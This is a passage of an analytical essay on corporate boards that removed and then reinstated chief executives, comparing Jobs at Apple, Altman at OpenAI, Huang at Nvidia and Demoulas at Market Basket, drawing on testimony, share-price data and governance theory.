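The directors' decision looks reasonable given what they knew in the spring of 1985. Jobs's division was missing its sales targets and deadlines, he was undermining the chief executive, and his plan would have reduced support for the Apple II, which earned most of the company's money. Desktop publishing counts in Jobs's favour, since Sculley acknowledges that it was Jobs's idea and that the printer was on sale before he left. But Sculley argues that the computers of 1985 were too slow for desktop publishing, and that Apple needed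 the Apple II's profits until faster ones arrived.

Apple's decline in the 1990s is weak evidence against the board's decision. It came after several years of success, and competition from Windows, the failed lawsuit against Microsoft and the choices of Sculley's successors could all explain it. Some observers in 1985 predicted trouble once Apple needed completely new products, which fits the idea that Jobs was hard to replace. But they expected that trouble within a year or two, and the Macintosh was thriving by then.

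Jobs's record at NeXT also counts against the popular verdict, because it makes it hard to conclude that Apple would have prospered in those years under him. Free to follow his own judgement at NeXT, he produced an admired computer that cost about $10,000 and that few universities wanted to buy. He might have done better with Apple's money and dealers, but he himself had told Lubenow that he was "probably not the best person in the world" to lead Apple to revenues of five or ten billion dollars.

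Jobs may have changed, which would reconcile the failures with the later triumph. Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian (2026), in *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"*, argue that Apple took him back only after he had learned how to lead. They add that Sonnenfeld, who knew him well, found him changed by his years away from Apple. Farquhar records that Sculley, who has an obvious interest in this view, told Forbes in 2013 that Jobs had "learned a lot in those years in the wilderness". If they are right, the dismissal helped to make Jobs the leader Apple later needed, and keeping him in 1985 would not have brought the same success twelve years earlier.

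The opposing view is that Jobs had his gifts all along and Apple wasted them. Supporters can point out that he insisted on a few well-designed products before and after his years away from Apple. Sculley's interview suggests a third explanation, that the technology changed more than Jobs did. On this account, the same principles failed in 1985 and at NeXT because the hardware was too slow or expensive, and succeeded after 1997 because it had become fast and affordable enough.

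All three explanations predict an early failure followed by a late success, and nobody can observe an Apple that kept Jobs from 1985 to 1997. The case is also famous partly because Jobs came back. Founders who lost similar fights and faded away are much less likely to be remembered.

The stronger criticism of Apple is that it lost Jobs altogether, which could have been a mistake even if the board was right to take the Macintosh division away from him and dismiss him as a manager. In April the directors had wanted him to stay on and think about products. By July Sculley was telling analysts that Jobs had no part in running the company, and Jobs, by his own account, had nothing to do. In September Michael Moritz, who had written a book about Apple, said that both the company and Jobs would be better off if they were still together.

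## OpenAI and Sam Altman, 2023

Jobs's removal from Apple held partly because Sculley was already running the company and few employees could leave for a job with Jobs. OpenAI's directors had neither advantage when they dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back in charge within five days. Much of what happened during those days is now public because Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued Altman and the company in 2024, and the main participants testified in 2025 and 2026.

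### A nonprofit board in control of a business

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it restructured to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board kept control of everything. When OpenAI announced Altman's dismissal, it said the board's fundamental responsibility was to advance the organisation's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a form of AI more capable than people, benefits all of humanity. The directors had no matching duty to make money for investors, and the independent ones held no shares. Investors, even Microsoft, could not vote the directors out because the nonprofit had no shareholders.

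The board had six members in November 2023. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was both OpenAI's president and the board's chairman. The other four, who voted to dismiss Altman, were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre.

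Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that it had not been feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". The remaining directors could not agree on new ones. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes Toner's testimony that Altman helped deadlock the board over adding an expert in AI safety, and generally proposed people from commercial startups instead. In April 2023 Altman had also suggested that D'Angelo should leave because of a conflict of interest. Toner thought this was an excuse to remove a director who had become more active.

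Hermalin and Weisbach's model describes this kind of bargaining over board seats. If Altman had filled two of the vacancies with allies, four votes would not have been a majority.

### The case against Altman

At the request of the three independent directors, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it to them in a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

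McCauley confirmed six complaints in the testimony that Heath quotes. By her account, Altman had delayed appointing a safety expert to the board. He had not told the directors about ChatGPT before its release. Nor had he told them about a test in India of GPT-4, a more advanced model, which went ahead without approval from a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft. He had told them that this committee had approved three changes to GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that it had approved only one. He had also wrongly claimed both that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for the committee to review another model, GPT-4 Turbo, and that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board.

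Toner described the grounds for dismissing Altman as a pattern rather than a single act. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026), she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little.

The directors' evidence had a serious weakness. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people they concerned. He testified that checking them had not occurred to him, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati, however, stood by her own complaints. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reported that, in testimony the court heard in 2026, she said Altman would tell one person one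 thing and another person the opposite.

Altman rejected the accusation, telling the jury in May 2026 that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). When Musk's lawyer suggested that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, he answered, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

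### 16 to 22 November 2023

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision the next day. They also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay on as president, but he left with Altman.

That weekend the directors considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Sutskever testified that he joined a call with Anthropic's leaders on Saturday or Sunday, and that they were excited but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost at once. Sutskever opposed the merger, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. He did not know which company had approached the other. Drew, a reporter for The Information, pointed out that the merger could have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of OpenAI.

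The directors also seem to have discussed taking Altman back, since he complained in a text that they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". But on Sunday 19 November they said they stood by their decision. Murati was by then working for Altman's return, so they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reproduces the texts between Murati and Altman that night. When he asked at about half past two on Monday morning whether things were going well or badly, she replied that they were "directionally very bad".

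Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had meanwhile offered to hire Altman, Brockman and every OpenAI employee. On 20 November, staff sent the board a letter threatening to resign and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, although he had signed the dismissal document four days earlier.

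The two sides reached a deal late the next day. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, dated 21 November, Nadella (2023) called the changes to the board a first step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance". By Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo kept his, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board.

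### What the signatures prove

Two of the letter's signatories, Sutskever and Murati, had done more than almost anyone else to bring about Altman's dismissal, so the letter is an unreliable measure of loyalty to him, though it is often treated as one. Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed" otherwise. Murati said that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive despite her complaints, and that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

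Many employees probably felt loyal to Altman, and hundreds posted hearts online to support his return. But their slogan, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", could equally express loyalty to colleagues, and some staff may have signed the employee letter because everyone around them was signing it. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", so he at least had seen no sign of intense devotion beforehand.

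Employees also had a lot of money at stake. While Microsoft was discussing hiring most of the team, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated that buying out employees' shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. The lower figure averages more than $30 million per employee, though holdings were surely very uneven. Anyone who thought the dismissal put that money at risk had good reason to sign the letter, but also good reason not to leave unless Microsoft made up the loss, since shares in an abandoned company would be worth little.

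Sutskever testified that on the Saturday after the dismissal he was not concerned about his own shares, although his stake was worth about $4 billion. His testimony is the only evidence on that point. When he testified, he still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

Nearly all the staff were therefore willing to sign a threat to leave, but the signatures do not show how many would have gone, because the board settled before anyone had to choose. The executives' private actions provide some stronger evidence. Lightcap's estimate suggests that they were seriously working out how to move the staff. On Monday morning Murati asked Nadella for a public show of support so that OpenAI would not "lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. Her message is better evidence of real fear than the letter because she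 wrote it in private, with no audience to impress.

Murati said at a conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have disintegrated if she had not acted, 凤凰网科技 reported. She may be right, and Sutskever and Nadella had similar fears at the time. But she has an obvious interest in this account, and her refusal to support the directors was one reason the company was in danger.

### Microsoft's leverage

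Microsoft was unusually well placed to take in the staff. A filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted by Heath, describes a 2023 agreement that gave Microsoft rights to all of OpenAI's technology except AGI, so employees who moved could probably have continued much the same work. Under the coordination argument, the offer made leaving depend much less on what everyone else did.

Microsoft also needed those employees. Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI" by relying on it for its core AI technology, according to GeekWire. He wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the court, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

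Nadella was still saying publicly on 19 November that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI, but he also helped privately to negotiate Altman's return. In a text to Murati, Altman said he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that a proposed board arrangement "doesn't work". Nadella also objected to two possible directors, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board in March 2024.

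This is good evidence that Microsoft influenced the terms of the settlement. Microsoft's effect on the decision to settle is harder to isolate, but the staff named the company in their letter as the place they would go. Without its offer to hire them, they would have had to threaten to scatter across the industry, which would have been harder for 700 people to agree on over a weekend.

### The board's silence

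Apple's employees could see in 1985 that the Macintosh was missing its sales targets. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, were complaining about what Altman had told them in private, so nobody outside the boardroom could judge the complaint unless the directors explained it. They said publicly only that he had not been consistently candid and, two days later, that his "lack of transparency" had undermined their supervision, and they gave no examples.

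Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors either, and called their handling of the dismissal "amateur city". They had not warned him beforehand, although Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. The staff who signed the letter objected specifically to how the board had dismissed Altman.

Murati said she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, but on the Sunday night she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". They had apparently explained themselves to her by then, but too late and to too few people.

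The directors may have said so little because a list of incidents would have invited questions about where it came from. Much of the information came from Murati, who had not told her own team, and Sutskever had verified little of it. If this guess is right, the silence resulted partly from how the directors had prepared their case, and a better press release would not have been enough.

### No committed successor

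The directors announced that they had "the utmost confidence" in Murati and expected a seamless transition. Toner testified that Murati had told them she did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner said that Murati's own support would have made it legitimate, and that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail without realizing that the outcome depended on her.

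The directors had a chance to discover Murati's position before they voted. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever had talked to her about removing Altman "for a long time". But the directors seem to have mistaken her willingness to complain about Altman for willingness to replace him, and they voted without a public commitment from her.

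This was probably their most damaging mistake. An interim leader who defended the decision could have told staff that she shared the directors' concerns, and employees who doubted three outside directors might have believed her. Instead, the directors had to find someone else within two days. Shear had no record at OpenAI, and the staff complained in their letter about Murati's replacement as well as Altman's dismissal. The Anthropic merger would have brought in an experienced leader, but it might well have provoked even more resistance.

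### The settlement, the review and the trial

Toner and McCauley gave up their seats but won some concessions. Meyer (2023) reported in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that Altman had to accept an internal investigation into his conduct before the dismissal. D'Angelo, who had voted to remove him, stayed on the board.

The value of the investigation depended on who supervised it. Taylor and Summers made up the committee that hired WilmerHale. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director. She also recalled that Taylor himself may have raised concerns about his many connections to Altman. Sutskever had no reason to doubt either man's independence, but felt too removed from the investigation to judge its quality.

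Stokel-Walker notes that WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. The two are hard to separate here, because three of McCauley's six complaints were about what Altman had told, or failed to tell, the directors about safety reviews.

The trial produced much of the evidence on the dismissal, but the jury did not have to decide whether the board had been right in 2023. Musk's claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. He did ask the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, among other remedies. Altman was still chief executive in November 2026, six months after he testified.

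### Was the dismissal a mistake?

One view is that the directors made a sound decision and carried it out badly. Their complaints were specific, several people shared them, and a board cannot easily supervise a chief executive whose word it does not trust. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. He was answering a question from OpenAI's lawyer, who had an interest in making the old board look careless, but the lack of a successor supports his account.

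On this view, the dismissal might have lasted if the board had warned Microsoft and lined up a committed successor. But both steps would have meant telling more people about the plan, and Sutskever was convinced that Altman would stop it if he found out. The board could have published its reasons after the dismissal without that risk.

Altman's supporters can reply that the dismissal was a mistake and the reversal corrected it. The directors relied heavily on second-hand evidence and did not foresee the staff revolt. The review did not lead to Altman's removal, and investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion by May 2026. But that valuation is not evidence of whether he told the directors the truth. The directors may also have been right to dismiss him and right to take him back once the staff had threatened to leave.

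A more sceptical view is that the board never had real authority over Altman, because he controlled much of what it knew, and its investor and staff could rebuild the business elsewhere. This fits Aghion and Tirole's account, in which real authority depends on information, and helps to explain why the directors' legal position had so little effect once the staff had somewhere else to work.

But the directors could have refused to give way, because even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three could have outvoted him. Murati texted Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits". Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent. A threat to destroy a company has little force against directors who would accept its destruction, and the nonprofit's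 mission arguably allowed them to accept it. But although the directors had the authority to keep Altman out, they probably could not have kept the company together without him, and in the end they gave way.

### Removing the chief executive today

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance shareholders' interests against a public mission and the interests of others it affects. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can appoint and remove every director of the company.

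Under Delaware law, the company's board can dismiss Altman by majority vote unless the charter or bylaws say otherwise. If the board refused, the Foundation's directors could replace its members with people willing to dismiss him.

In practice nearly the same people would make both decisions. In May 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and all but one also sat on the company's board, according to Courthouse News. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. If everyone attended on a company board of seven, four votes would be enough to dismiss Altman, the same number as in 2023. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the old board had considered as a director before it dismissed Altman. He can observe the company's board but has no vote.

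The new rules do not reduce the staff's leverage. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, October 2026) draws on internal messages to describe a more recent dispute, in which Brockman gave way to employees.

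## Nvidia and Jensen Huang, 2026

Three years after OpenAI's reversal, the board of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, parted with its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and took him back twelve days later. Huang had co-founded the company and led it for 33 years. The directors avoided some of the OpenAI board's mistakes. Their interim leader had agreed to serve until they found a permanent one, and nobody reported a rival offering jobs to the whole staff. They still reinstated Huang under pressure, mainly from the stock market and the White House.

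### The resignation and the return

Huang's trouble began with press reports that he had had affairs with subordinates and with Alice Huang (no relation), an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. US officials suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Jensen Huang has acknowledged the relationship with her. *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) cites a senior administration official who argued that the intelligence never established that he was compromised or had knowingly broken US law. The directors also had to consider whether he had been honest with them, and Tian and two Yale colleagues write that he misled the board about his relationships.

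Nvidia's regulatory filing dates Huang's departure to 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026). The company announced it the next day. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a director, became the board's first chair. On 17 November, when Nvidia reported its quarterly results, Jones said that the board "does not intend to reinstate" Huang. At a meeting the following day, Jones told employees that the directors had acted over personal conduct and a "lack of candor", and again ruled out a return. The meeting closed with Tom Petty's "I Won't Back Down", according to 凤凰网's *英伟达全员大会细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting. On 23 November Nvidia announced that the directors had voted unanimously to bring Huang back.

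After his return, Huang told staff that he had resigned because he had violated the company's code of conduct, and that he would have asked them to resign for the same reason, according to the recording transcribed in *TRANSCRIPT* (Kabas, 2026). Tian and colleagues write that he stepped down under pressure from the board. Both accounts may be true. Within a week he offered to come back and the board refused, so by then the directors were keeping him out against his will.

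### Employees and the petition

Many employees asked for Huang's return, but few seem to have threatened to leave. Lilly (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Staff Rally For Jensen's Return In Internal Post Topping 1,600 Comments* that an internal suggestion box, which employees had started using before he resigned, drew more than 1,600 comments, many calling for him to come back. A week later, Hindustan Times' *Colette Kress's leadership under strain as 10,000 ‘employees’ seek Jensen Huang's return* (2026) put the number at 10,000, though the quotation marks in its headline leave some doubt about who those people were. Nvidia employs tens of thousands of people, so even 10,000 would be a minority. At OpenAI, more than nine in ten employees had signed an explicit threat to resign.

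TechSpot reported that one Nvidia engineer quit over Huang's departure, and that after Huang returned, the engineer admitted he "may have moved too quickly". TechSpot also published *Jensen Huang talks succession, Trump, and therapy in his first all-hands meeting* (2026).

Opinion inside the company was also divided. One AI engineer called Huang the soul and brain of Nvidia. But three current and former employees told The New York Times that his closeness to President Donald Trump and his position on AI safety testing had alienated some staff over the past year. Chris Malachowsky, another co-founder, choked up at the 18 November meeting as he said how much the breach of company standards troubled him.

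Kress tried to keep employees from leaving by promising pay rises and earlier share grants, according to Freedman's (2026) *Nvidia promises employee pay raises, equity before December to quell unrest*. Hoffmann and Vladimirov recommend similar measures based on their model of worker runs. Nobody reported a mass departure, but Huang's absence was too short to show whether the promises prevented one.

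A public petition for Huang's return collected more than 180,000 signatures, according to *5 reasons Nvidia changed its mind about Jensen Huang* (Scribner, 2026). Elon Musk, Epic Games founder Tim Sweeney and Garry Tan, head of the startup investor Y Combinator, also called for him to come back. The petition was probably the weakest pressure on the board, because signing it required no sacrifice and most signers could neither vote Nvidia's shares nor resign from the company. Employees' appeals and the petition were well under way when Jones twice refused to reinstate Huang, so neither was enough by itself.

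### What the share price measures

Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 14% at the opening on 12 November and rose by 31% on the day Huang returned. Those changes suggest that he accounted for a large fraction of the company's value, but the closing prices are harder to interpret. The prices below are approximate, calculated from the percentage changes reported in the news.

| Date | News | Closing price | Change on the day |
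|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Board accepts the resignation but has not announced it | about $174 | |
| 12 November | Nvidia announces the resignation | $166.19 | −4.3% |
| 20 November | Last trading day before the return | about $126 | |
| 23 November | Nvidia announces the return | about $165 | +31% |
| 24 November | Huang addresses staff | $155.38 | −5.9% |

Nvidia's shares had recovered most of their opening loss by the close on 12 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). The S&P 500 slipped 0.35% that day, so an event study would put the loss at about 4%, or about $160 billion for a company worth around $4 trillion. The rival chipmakers AMD and Broadcom each gained more than 5%, which suggests that investors expected them to take business from Nvidia.

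That 4% may understate what investors thought Huang was worth. Nvidia's shares fell 12.75% over the five trading days to 13 November while the main indexes rose, according to EconoTimes. Some investors who sold before the announcement may have guessed that he would go. Others may have kept their shares because they expected him back soon or hoped his exit would contain the scandal. The 4% could also overstate his value, since a sudden resignation might have convinced some investors that the allegations were worse than they had thought.

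Nvidia lost far more between 12 and 20 November, when its shares fell another 24% even though it had just reported its first quarterly revenue above $100 billion, with sales and profits double those of a year earlier. During those days Jones ruled out Huang's return, and AI shares generally fell sharply. The two causes are hard to separate because Nvidia's investments and financial guarantees support many other AI companies, as *Jensen out* (Fried, Mills and Curi, 2026) explained. If investors feared that a new chief executive would withdraw that support, Huang's absence would have pulled down other companies' shares too. An event study that subtracted the fall in AI shares would then remove part of the effect it was supposed to measure.

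On 23 November Nvidia's shares rose back almost exactly to their closing price on the day the company announced Huang's resignation. That morning investors learned who would run the company, and also that the government did not consider Huang a security risk, which made a damaging legal case look less likely. The rise would imply that Nvidia is worth about 24% less without Huang only if he alone accounted for all of it.

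Investors could also expect favours from the government. Nvidia needs Washington's permission to sell its advanced chips to China, and under an earlier deal with Trump it gives the government 15% of its revenue from selling older chips there. Trump had publicly argued for Huang's return and called him a "National Treasure" afterwards, so he had some reason to want Nvidia to do well. If no other executive could have won that goodwill, losing it would be a real drawback of replacing Huang, even though it has little to do with how well he runs the company. But if the administration would have punished Nvidia for refusing to take him back, part of the rise in the share price was relief at avoiding a fight with the president.

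The slump in AI shares continued after the rebound. On 24 November AMD fell nearly 9%, and two cloud companies that depend on Nvidia's chips fell about 11%, as Dina (2026) reported in *‘I made some terrible mistakes’*. Nvidia was still worth almost $2 trillion less than at its October peak.

Investors probably thought Huang was worth more than 4% of the company but much less than 24%. Even 4% would be a very large loss for a board to accept. The directors also had to decide while the price was still falling, without knowing how much of the fall they could reverse.

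### The president's campaign

Huang's allies began lobbying within hours of his resignation. *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes their efforts, drawing on reporting by the Financial Times and The New York Times. The group included Uber founder Travis Kalanick and several technology investors. One ally arranged a 45-minute call between Huang and Vice President JD Vance. Kress, who was running the company, took no part in the talks.

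After days of calling for Huang's return, Trump came back from a trip to China and asked Vance to speak to Huang. Vance then worked to get the board an assurance that the administration did not consider Huang a national security threat, and a statement that he was not facing criminal charges. Trump said he had first checked with the attorney general and his intelligence chief, because he could not recommend Huang and then see him indicted. On the evening of Sunday 22 November, Trump called into the board's meeting. "I convinced them," he told CNBC the next day (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026, *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*).

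Huang told staff it was "completely untrue" that he was back because Trump had pressured the board. Each man has an interest in his own version, since Trump likes to take credit and Huang would not want to owe his job to a politician. But the board said its confidence that Huang's return posed no security risk was based on government input. Trump also conceded that the share price had helped him, saying the directors were much easier to convince than they would have been a week and a half earlier. That admission is more believable than his boast because it gives the market some of the credit.

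Aghion and Tirole's model helps explain how a president with no vote could have so much influence. Nvidia's directors could ask Huang about his relationships, but they could not find out for themselves what the intelligence agencies knew about Alice Huang. The government had that information, and the president strongly preferred one outcome. The directors were therefore in the position of the model's uninformed board, with good reason to accept the recommendation anyway.

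Relying on the government in this way was risky. Trump's advisers did not all agree with him at first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called for an outside chief executive and a "dramatic shakeup" at Nvidia the week before, then softened his position on the Sunday. An assurance that Huang faced no charges also did not establish that he had done nothing wrong, and by 25 November Trump had said that a pardon was an option. Several investigations were still open, including one by House committees that had scheduled interviews with Huang for 1 December and with Nvidia's general counsel for the next day. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked which officials had given the board input.

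Trump also had a financial interest. He held Nvidia shares worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, according to his disclosure. The White House says outside managers run his portfolio and he has no say in it. His stated reasons were that Huang's absence was dragging down the market and that a Chinese company might hire Huang.

The timing suggests that the share price and the government's assurances mattered more than the other pressures. On 18 November the board was still refusing, despite appeals from employees, the petition and Trump's public support for Huang. By the evening of 22 November the shares had fallen further, Vance had worked on the assurances, and Trump was speaking to the directors himself. The board also says it held several meetings with Huang before deciding. These may have changed some directors' minds, but outsiders cannot verify this.

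### No successor

Nvidia had no successor ready when Huang left. Kress knew the company well, but her career had been in finance, and Scribner reported that some people doubted she could match Huang's technical ability. The board hired an outside search firm and considered executives from several industries. Jones told employees that looking for another Huang was unrealistic, but that there were good managers with engineering experience. He may have been right, but he could not name one, and such searches usually take months.

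Huang has defended the lack of a succession plan. TechSpot reported that he told staff he had 60 direct reports, each in effect running their own business, and that the board should choose among such people according to what Nvidia needed when he left. "All day long, this company can run autonomously, and you saw it," he said. This is a strange argument from someone whose supporters had just persuaded the board that it needed him. Eleven days of designing and selling chips according to existing plans are also weak evidence that Nvidia can run without him, because they don't test whether anyone else could decide what to build next.

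Having 60 people report to one leader may also make that leader harder to replace. Each of the 60 knows one part of the business, and perhaps only Huang regularly sees how the parts fit together. Rajan and Zingales would expect this arrangement to give him power, though he may have chosen it simply because he thinks companies work better with fewer layers of management. But the directors had accepted it for years, and as a result they had to choose in November between a finance chief and an unknown outsider.

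### The terms of return

Huang got back every post he had resigned. Nvidia also announced several checks on him. Jones would stay on as chair. A committee of independent directors would finish its investigation into the reported foreign intelligence effort to target Huang, and he promised to cooperate. Another committee of independent directors would oversee national security risks and compliance with trade rules. Nvidia would also look for a chief compliance officer, who would report to the board's governance committee.

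Few of these concessions were new. The board had begun the investigation before Huang resigned, made Jones chair when he left, and formed the security committee before announcing his return. The main addition was the compliance officer, who reports to a board committee. This matters because an officer who reported to Huang would depend on the person they might have to investigate. Huang also told staff that the human resources department would send the board feedback on him every month.

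The checks give the directors more ways to learn what Huang is doing but leave his control of the business intact, so they increase supervision without curtailing his power. This is a sensible response to a lack of candour if the directors act on what they learn. The Nvidia directors also kept their seats, at least at first, whereas three of the four OpenAI directors who voted against Altman lost theirs.

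### Was the board weak?

Sonnenfeld, one of Tian's co-authors, has studied boards for five decades and says he has never seen a weaker one. He and his colleagues object most strongly to the directors reinstating Huang before their own investigators had finished. They also point out that boards rarely take back chief executives who leave over misconduct. Hewlett-Packard did not rehire Mark Hurd, who left in 2010 over expense reports that concealed a relationship with a contractor, and Boeing did not rehire Harry Stonecipher, whom it removed in 2005 over a consensual affair.

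Primack (2026) argued in *The Jensen Huang saga is short on answers, long on speculation* that if Nvidia and its chief executive are too big to fail, the public deserves to know what happened.

The board defends Huang's return on the grounds that it had learned more. It announced that, after a series of meetings with him, the directors were satisfied with his candour and ability to lead, and that his return was in the best interests of shareholders, employees, partners and customers. Huang added that Nvidia does not automatically dismiss people who break its code of conduct, because managers consider the circumstances of each case.

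The government's assurances are one of the stronger parts of this defence, because they were new and dealt directly with the fear that Huang was a security risk. But they had no bearing on whether he had misled the directors. Five days after telling staff about a lack of candour, the board said it was satisfied on that point, without explaining what he had told it. He may have answered every question frankly in those meetings, but a person who wants his job back has a strong reason to be frank, so his answers that week were weak evidence that he would be frank after he returned.

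The directors could have made a better argument for reinstating Huang by citing shareholders' losses, which had reached about $1 trillion since Nvidia announced his resignation. A board that ignored such a loss to prove its independence would not obviously be serving shareholders. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court would probably uphold the reinstatement as readily as the original decision, even with the investigation unfinished. But directors who say the losses compelled them to reinstate Huang also admit that they misjudged this risk, or didn't consider it, when they accepted his resignation.

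The reversal may make Huang harder to remove in the future. If the investigation finds something worse than the directors knew in November, they will still have the legal right to dismiss him but may still have no successor. Investors, employees and the White House will also remember that the board changed its mind within a week of insisting it would not, and will have good reason to wait for another reversal.

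## Market Basket: one chief executive dismissed in 2014 and again in 2025

The board of the supermarket chain Market Basket dismissed Arthur T. Demoulas in 2014, but resistance brought him back within the summer. That reversal did not protect him from a later board, which dismissed him again in 2025, and he has stayed out. The two dismissals are the nearest thing to a repeated trial because the company and the chief executive were the same, though much else changed in the eleven years between them.

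### The 2014 walkout

Two branches of the Demoulas family owned the company and had been at odds since a lawsuit in 1990. Demoulas became chief executive in 2008 and ran the stores very well, but he told his directors in 2012 that there was "only one boss in the company". In June 2014 a relative who had usually backed him switched sides, which gave the rival branch a majority of the votes. That branch replaced two directors, and the new board majority dismissed Demoulas for refusing to meet with the board or give it information.

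The walkout that followed lasted six weeks, according to Boston 25 News. Hundreds of warehouse workers and drivers refused to deliver fresh produce, and many suppliers stopped filling orders. Some customers stayed away in sympathy and others because the shelves were empty. In his 2026 ruling on the second dismissal, Laster found that the company had lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and come close to bankruptcy.

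In July Demoulas proposed that he and his three sisters buy out their cousins. In August the cousins agreed to sell their 50.5% stake for $1.6 billion, a purchase financed with debt. Unlike OpenAI's directors, who took Altman back themselves, the owners behind Demoulas's dismissal could sell to people who wanted him back.

Demoulas has always said that he had nothing to do with the walkout, but Laster did not believe him. Before the dismissal, Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the other side of the family fired him. Laster compared his denial to saying that Henry II never ordered the murder of Thomas Becket. Whether Demoulas was involved matters for the second dismissal, because a board can do more to prevent a walkout that depends on a few organisers than one that starts by itself.

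### A new board

After the buyout, Demoulas owned about 28% of the company, each sister owned just over 20%, and a trust for their children held the rest. The sisters could outvote him if they acted together, but he shut them out of the business and called them "non-working shareholders". Between 2019 and 2023 they put three outsiders on the five-member board: Steve Collins, who ran an investment firm; Jay Hachigian, a corporate lawyer; and Michael Keyes, a real estate executive.

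These directors did not think Demoulas was bad at running supermarkets. In April 2024 they joined the rest of the board in giving him a raise and a bonus. Soon afterwards Collins sent Hachigian and one sister's lawyer grades for Demoulas, with an A for managing the business and a D for communication, succession and his handling of the family. Hachigian listed the board's options and wrote that doing nothing would only postpone the fight, and that replacing Demoulas soon was less likely to disrupt the company than replacing him later.

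At a meeting in August 2024, the board made five requests of Demoulas. It wanted regular budgets, a say on building projects above $10 million, presentations from other managers, and a successor who was not one of his children. It also asked him not to celebrate the tenth anniversary of the walkout. Hachigian accepted that the publicity would probably be good for the company, but he thought it would strengthen Demoulas in a future fight. His concern fits the coordination model, because a celebration would have reminded all the employees at once that a walkout had worked. The publicity campaign went ahead five days after the meeting.

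Demoulas made no real progress on the list. In January 2025 he went round the table asking each director whether they would fire him despite the company's results. Hachigian and Collins said they would, depending on the circumstances.

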